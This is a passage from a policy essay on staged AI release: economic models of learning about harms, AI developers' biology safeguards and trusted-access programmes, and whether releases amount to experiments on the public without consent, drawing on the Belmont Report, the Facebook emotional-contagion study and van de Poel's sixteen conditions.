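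Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed that harm becomes visible only through use. In this two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the level of adoption. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI also causes damage of 4 per period, and the planner puts the chance of harm at 35%. The first period then has an expected loss of 0.4. But full adoption ensures that the planner discovers any harm and stops, so the second period has an expected gain of 0.65. Immediate full adoption is therefore worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

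That example assumes the planner can reverse the adoption. If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a pessimistic one bolder. With the same benefit and damage and a 20% chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere, but one who can learn should start with two-thirds adoption. With a 28% chance, a planner who could learn nothing wouldn't adopt it at all, but one who can learn should start with about 43% adoption. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine whether a release should be fast or slow.

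Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allowed for learning from both use and the passage of time, including about delayed side effects. They assumed that nobody can scale the technology back, and that the firm gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. They recommended that the regulator cap how far the firm can expand in each period and adjust the cap as information arrives. This policy gives society the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants. If the firm expands more slowly than the cap allows, society does at least as well as if the firm had expanded right up to the cap.

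OpenAI's limit of 1,000 new DALL·E 2 users a week was a speed limit of this kind, but self-imposed. Speed limits are particularly useful when misuse takes a long time to discover. If a fraud takes three months to discover, doubling the number of users won't make the first victims notice any sooner.

### Which models fit misuse?

Gans's model fits spam and ordinary fraud fairly well. Developers have learned how common such misuse is mainly by watching users, the damage grows with the number of users, and a developer can restrict a hosted model. Gans was also writing mainly about harms with precedents, such as misinformation and cybersecurity threats.

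None of the three models of technology adoption fits an engineered pathogen, because in all of them the damage grows with adoption. In Gans's model, a stage that reaches 1% of the economy has a 1% chance of revealing harm, and the damage is 1% of the full amount. If a single attacker can cause a pandemic, starting small still makes an attack less likely, but an attack that reveals the danger does the full damage, even at a stage where the chance of one was only 1%.

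It is more helpful here to ask, as Fisher and Hanemann did, whether anyone can get the information without any development, and if not, how much development it takes. An oil company may have to drill a few wells to find out whether there is oil. But biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, and Fisher and Hanemann thought that information about environmental harm usually came from this kind of research.

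Researchers can test whether an unreleased model helps novices with laboratory work in biology. Those tests can't measure how many people will try to make a biological weapon, although monitoring of weaker models and police intelligence may give some idea. Because a developer can learn much of what it needs while it waits, the argument for delay is stronger for biology than for spam.

### What developers do in biology

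In its March 2025 safety statement, OpenAI conceded that a model's risks may one day become "unacceptable even relative to benefits". Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) went further and said it would not be acceptable to wait and see whether a biological attack occurs before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

OpenAI expected its next models to reach the High level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training create biological or chemical threats. Its promise to reduce the risks of such models before release would soon apply. The company's safety head, Johannes Heidecke, said the safeguards needed "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Futurism reported that he also said neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be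 enough.

A spam filter that missed only 1 message in 100,000 would be excellent. But if a filter for harmful requests has the same error rate, and 1,000 people make 100 such requests each, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. This overstates the danger, because one answer is unlikely to be enough to make a weapon.

OpenAI therefore relied on several safeguards at once. It trained its models to give the public general explanations of sensitive biology without step-by-step instructions. Automated monitors blocked suspicious answers and could pass cases to human reviewers. The company could also suspend accounts or, in the worst cases, tell the police. It paired biologists with red teamers, who specialize in breaking safeguards, because few people in either group could both attack a model and judge whether its answers were dangerous.

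OpenAI was also preparing laboratory studies of how well novices did on harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. Such studies can provide evidence about a model without giving anyone a weapon. But OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people might make weapons, and could not definitively predict real misuse.

OpenAI still learned from public use, because it had already put early versions of these safeguards on released models below the High level, such as o3. It used that experience to improve its detection systems and human review. This is iterative deployment at a safer level of capability. A developer can learn this way whether alerts reach the right reviewer, even if no user ever tries to make a pathogen.

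According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei believed by January 2026 that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology training, through the whole process of making a bioweapon. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of requests related to bioweapons. When it released Fable 5 that June, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

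Anthropic said it adopted the broader block because it was concerned that well-resourced people would seek help with highly dangerous research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic's Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although the company had not trained its models for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

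This policy resembles another proposal from Acemoglu and Lensman, a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk industries can use a technology freely while high-risk ones wait. Anthropic divided access to a single model by subject in a similar way, so programmers could use nearly all of Fable while most biologists had to wait. This limits the benefits lost to caution, provided the classifier correctly identifies requests about biology.

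Both companies give selected biologists more access than the public. Anthropic planned to open its programme for biologists to only a small number of researchers at first. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026 and expanded access a month later for vetted developers and US government partners. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls trusted access "the deployment approach for this work". The company monitors these users, can narrow or revoke their access, and excludes dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful.

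Trusted access reduces the risk mainly by reducing the number of people who could cause a disaster. If one user in a million would carry out a successful attack, 100 million unrestricted users would include 100 successful attackers. Suppose that a vetted biologist is 100 times more likely to succeed than an ordinary user, because skill raises the chance more than vetting lowers it. A programme with 1,000 biologists would then have about a 10% chance of including a successful attacker, which is a huge improvement but still far from perfect. The people Anthropic blocked in September were scientists, so professional credentials are not enough to show that someone's work is safe.

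Outsiders have little evidence about how well trusted-access programmes control the risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that assessments of biological risk have largely focused on standard releases and have covered these programmes less consistently. It also found limited visibility into how developers monitor and respond to biological risks before and after release.

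Developers receive much more evidence when a filter is too strict than when it is too loose, because biologists complain. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filter in August. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) followed models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November, using 542 prompts that ranged from harmless biology to the most dangerous topics. Most results were stable, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering about 57%.

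Biologists gain from such changes, and the filter may be no weaker against dangerous requests. But a filter for biological weapons could be too loose for years before anyone noticed, unlike a spam filter, where more spam soon appears. A developer that adjusts its filters only in response to user reports will tend to loosen them. Regular tests with dangerous prompts, like SecureBio's, can provide some of the missing evidence, as long as the developer runs them before and after each change.

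## Is the public being used as a test population without its consent?

A staged release could teach a developer a great deal and still wrong the people it exposed to harm. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that showing AI tools to the world early, "while still somewhat broken", was critical to getting enough feedback to make them right. In *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*, Mims (2023) replied that tech companies were running a massive experiment on everyone else. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Mims it was like putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to see whether people got cancer.

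The objection has three premises:

1. A developer that releases a system to learn how people misuse it is experimenting on people.
2. Anyone who experiments on people needs their informed consent, an independent review and a fair way of choosing them.
3. Staged release and iterative deployment have none of these.

If all three are true, developers should not release systems in this way, however much they learn.

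### Where the standards come from

The standards in the second premise come from medicine. In the Tuskegee study, US researchers left poor black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment was available, so they could follow the disease. A 1974 law created a national commission on research ethics. The commission set out its principles in *The Belmont Report*, which the US health department (HHS) published five years later. The principles are respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. The commission derived from them the duties to obtain informed consent, weigh risks against benefits and select subjects fairly. It also said that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed.

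The commission wrote about biomedical and behavioural research. In a footnote, it declined to make policy on social experiments because they might raise very different problems. Anyone who applies its principles to a new technology therefore needs to argue that they fit that case.

Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) traces that argument to two earlier works. In a 1983 textbook, Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experiment that requires informed consent. In 1994, Krohn and Weyer described society as a laboratory, because some risks of a new technology become visible only when people use it. More recently, Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, called generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation. Taylor wants regulators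 to widen the definition of an experiment to include digital tests on whole populations.

### Does a release count as research?

The Common Rule, the US rule on research with human subjects, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge" (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). The staged release of GPT-2 came close to meeting this definition. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, arranged studies with universities and published the results for other developers to use. It also published insights from GPT-3 that it said it could not have gained without real-world deployment. A company that monitors its users only to adjust its own filters is doing something more like quality control.

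Even a release that fits the definition usually falls outside the rule, which covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. When officials revised the rule in 2017, they decided not to extend it even to clinical trials without federal funding, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The rule also exempts some public health monitoring, including tracking injuries from consumer products. AI developers do similar monitoring after a release, but the exemption applies only when a public health authority is involved.

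The law therefore doesn't require AI companies to seek review, but they may still have a moral reason to. Some philosophers doubt that *experiment* is the right word. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) cites critics who think the idea of technology as a social experiment is irrelevant, or stretches the word so far that it is no longer useful. *Editors’ Overview* summarises Kroes's argument that nobody controls a whole society the way a scientist controls an experiment.

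These are good reasons not to call every new product an experiment. They are weaker against staged release, because a developer that chooses the first users, limits what they can do and records the results has a fair amount of control. The developer also exposes people to the system partly to learn from what happens, which is what worries the critics. The first premise is therefore plausible for a release designed to produce evidence, and less so for an ordinary product launch.

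By that standard, a company that releases a system to everyone and never looks at the results is not experimenting on the public, although it may do more harm than a company that studies them.

### The Facebook precedent

For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer posts with positive emotional content in their news feeds and others fewer with negative content, as Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* recounts. In June 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results for 689,003 users in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones in their own posts, and those who saw fewer positive posts did the reverse. The researchers concluded that emotions can spread between people who never meet face to face.

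The study caused an outcry within days. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints, that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no third party had reviewed the ethics of the study. Two of the researchers had university posts, but Cornell's review board had decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the chance to opt out (PNAS's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*) but did not retract the paper.

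The same two complaints apply to most AI releases, but the cases differ. Facebook knew which users' feeds it was changing and could have asked for their consent. It also set out to affect their moods. An AI developer doesn't want anyone to commit fraud with its product and can't identify the victims in advance. That makes the lack of consent easier to excuse, but the possible harm is much greater than a week of slightly lower mood.

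Researchers have been criticised for using AI systems on people without telling them. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher ran bots on 4chan that wrote 15,000 posts in a day, and a safety researcher accused him of human experiments "without consent or oversight", Fortune (2022) reported. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team published AI-written posts on Reddit from accounts posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The team argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The bioethicist Samia Hurst replied in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service and must be told about its risks, even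 low ones.

### Can terms of service be consent?

The Belmont commission divided informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The early users of DALL·E 2 came reasonably close to meeting all three conditions. They applied or accepted an invitation, they knew the system was a preview, and they could stop at any time. By contrast, someone who clicks "I agree" on a long legal document may not have read it, let alone understood that the company will study how people misuse the product.

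Consent is also less voluntary when people can't easily avoid a system. Mollen asks how anyone could meaningfully opt out of an AI system that an employer or a government office is testing. Even if the developer has a valid contract with the employer, the employee hasn't chosen to take part in the test.

A developer could argue that full disclosure would spoil the results, because attackers would change their behaviour if they knew how it monitored them. The commission allowed researchers to withhold information if doing so was truly necessary, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and they planned to inform people afterwards where appropriate. That standard would let a developer keep the details of its filters secret, but not a serious danger to its users.

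None of this helps people who never used the system, such as the women whose photos Grok altered. They may not count as human subjects under the Common Rule, which mainly covers people an investigator interacts with or holds private information about. Rules for research subjects can therefore leave out the people who most need protection.

A developer could not practically ask everyone who might be harmed for consent. Before releasing a text generator that might produce spam, it would need the consent of everyone with an email address. Van de Poel adds that requiring individual consent would give each of those people a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out almost any technology that can harm strangers.

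As a substitute for individual consent, Martin and Schinzinger suggested that developers publicise the information a rational person would need, and that a group representing people with similar interests and exposure consent for them. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA played a somewhat similar role with Sora 2, but only after users had made the offending videos, and most people have no union to protect their likeness. Van de Poel also points out that if the group had to decide unanimously, each member would have a veto again, and a majority decision would hardly be informed consent. With a new technology, some of the information a rational person would need doesn't yet exist.

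*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) offers researchers similar alternatives when they can't obtain individual consent: agreement from a community, public notice, or a waiver from an independent ethics board. The second premise is therefore too strong if it requires consent from each person affected, and would be more defensible if it also accepted a fair procedure in place of consent.

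### Would a release without study be better?

Defenders of staged release can reply that every new product is an experiment. Nobody asks pedestrians for permission before a new car goes on sale, although some cars will hit them. But governments set safety standards for cars, and drivers usually carry insurance that pays the people they injure. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, similarly told Mims in 2023 that drugs, transport and broadcasting all had standards for what companies could release to the public, while AI had none. The EU's AI Act has since set conditions for testing high-risk AI in the real world outside official test schemes, including informed consent and extra protection for vulnerable people, but these conditions don't make the general release of a chatbot a supervised trial.

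A stronger reply is that the alternative may be worse. If OpenAI had opened DALL·E 2 to everyone in April 2022, the people whom users might depict would have had no more say, and OpenAI could not have started blocking uploads of realistic faces while it still had few users. A critic who would have accepted the large release is therefore wrong to condemn the small one.

Some evidence suggests that people can object more to a trial than to either of the policies it compares. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about an organisation that either introduced one of two untested policies for everyone or ran a randomised trial to compare them. In a scenario about the design of driverless cars, 11.5% of participants called one policy inappropriate and 19% the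 other, but 28% objected to the trial.

In four experiments, 18% of participants who read about a trial commented that the people affected had not consented or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either. About 24% of those who read about a trial objected to it because it was an experiment, saying, for example, that it treated people as guinea pigs. Only one of the 791 people who read about a policy made that objection.

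Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the main finding and argue that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy in it. The figures for driverless cars are compatible with this. A trial includes both policies, so anyone who objects to either has a reason to object to the trial. If no one objected to both policies, 30.5% of people would have such a reason, slightly more than the 28% who objected to the trial. Adding together the objections to each policy also accounts for nearly all the objections to trials in the six other non-medical scenarios.

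Objections to the policies being tested don't fully explain why people object to experiments. In another study, a doctor prescribed one of two approved blood pressure drugs, which the participants knew only as A and B. More people objected to a trial of the drugs than their objections to each drug could explain. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) found that people can object to an experiment while approving of everything in it. Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the original effect but concluded from six modified versions that it was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reject that conclusion in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*. At least some people seem to hold trials to a stricter standard than untested policies, but it is unclear how common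 this is.

These surveys concerned randomised trials, and a staged release rarely assigns anyone at random. More importantly, the charge of inconsistency applies only to someone who would accept an immediate release to everyone. Kidd objects to putting the chemical in the water at all, whether for one street or a whole city. Riedl thought that the companies had released their chatbots too early. Both could ask a developer to do more tests before release without contradicting themselves. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often perfectly reasonable to demand consent before an untested policy is imposed.

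The reply therefore shows that releasing a system and studying the release is usually better than releasing the same system without studying it, but not that either is acceptable.

### Van de Poel's conditions

Van de Poel proposed 16 conditions for judging when such an experiment is acceptable without requiring everyone's consent. He started from the principles of medical ethics, compared how three codes for research on people apply them, and adapted the results to technologies whose risks are partly unknown and fall on whole communities. The first seven conditions are meant to prevent harm, mainly by introducing the technology gradually. The next two concern benefits and responsibilities. Conditions 10 to 13 replace individual consent, and the last three concern justice, partly to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit.

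GPT-2 is a useful test case because OpenAI documented its release fully. The verdicts below come from applying van de Poel's conditions to the events of 2019.

| Condition | Did the release of GPT-2 meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Partly. Researchers studied the larger versions before release, but OpenAI published the smallest at once |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly. OpenAI watched public forums but could not see private use |
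| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Partly. OpenAI could withhold the next version but not recall the last |
| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonable | Partly. The larger versions stayed private for months |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Yes. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months |
| 6. Flexibility, without locking society in | Partly. The timetable was flexible, but each publication was permanent |
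| 7. No damage to society's resilience | Probably. The delay gave people time to work on countermeasures |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefits | Yes. Uses included writing aids and code completion |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Partly. OpenAI ran the release, but nobody was in charge of what users did with their copies |
| 10. Informed subjects | Partly. The launch made headlines, but readers of machine-written text might not know what it was |
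| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | No |
| 12. Influence for subjects over the experiment | Partly. OpenAI consulted some likely targets but kept the decision |
| 13. Ability of subjects to withdraw | No. Nobody can opt out of receiving spam |
| 14. Protection or special benefit for vulnerable people | No. OpenAI could not control whom users targeted |
| 15. Fair distribution of risks and benefits | Doubtful. Users got a free tool, while other people would bear most of the harm |
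| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | No. OpenAI could not recall the model and set up no compensation scheme |

Van de Poel describes the conditions as a framework for argument. Each is a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, so a release can't be graded by counting the conditions it meets. OpenAI did best on gradual introduction and expected benefits, and worst on the conditions that give outsiders power or protection.

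OpenAI made some effort to consult outsiders. Solaiman and colleagues discussed GPT-2 with companies that disinformation campaigns might target and with activists who worked on online abuse, and OpenAI spoke about the release at Congress and other venues. The people consulted could warn OpenAI of dangers but had no power to stop the release.

A hosted system such as DALL·E 2 is easier to monitor, contain and stop. Mollen doubts that finding harm early helps much, because developers can't redesign a language model as easily as a toaster. But Mollen underestimates what developers can do with filters and account bans, although these don't change the model itself. Hosting still doesn't let people who never use the system opt out of being impersonated, and it doesn't create a public body to approve the release.

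Those failures matter more when the model is more dangerous. OpenAI had good reason to think the smallest GPT-2 would do little damage, so a formal public vote on it would have been excessive. The argument for outside approval is much stronger for a model that can write working exploits, because it could harm anyone who depends on a hospital or a power grid.

### Public say and compensation

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops, and that releasing systems step by step had brought more people into the conversation. People can discuss a tool better once they have tried it, but a discussion that begins after a release can't influence that release unless the developer is willing to reverse its decision.

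*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) tested one way to involve the public earlier, using input from members of the US public to write the principles for training a language model. The researchers acknowledged that they had not covered other important parts of AI development, and were wary of claiming democratic legitimacy. A similar public panel could decide how much misuse is acceptable before a release moves to its next stage, and set the stopping rules in advance. It would need access to the evidence and the power to delay the release; otherwise, the developer could treat its advice as market research. It would also have to include people from outside the developer's home country, because a hosted model can reach them the same day it reaches users at home.

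For systems that could do severe damage, elected governments are better placed to give the approval van de Poel has in mind. The US government's early access to models with strong hacking skills is a small step towards such approval, but developers can decline to take part.

Compensation would help people harmed by misuse who could not have been consulted beforehand. The United States already taxes vaccines to compensate the people they injure, because everyone benefits from vaccination while a few suffer its side effects. AI developers could contribute to a similar fund. If 1 user in 10,000 defrauded somebody of $1,000, full compensation would cost 10 cents per user. Having to pay would also give developers a financial reason to limit misuse.

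A compensation fund run by a single company would often fail, because a victim can rarely prove which voice cloner a fraudster used. A shared fund would avoid that problem, but victims would still have to show that AI was involved. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms. It can replace stolen savings, but it can't remove a sexual deepfake from other people's computers or make up for a pandemic.
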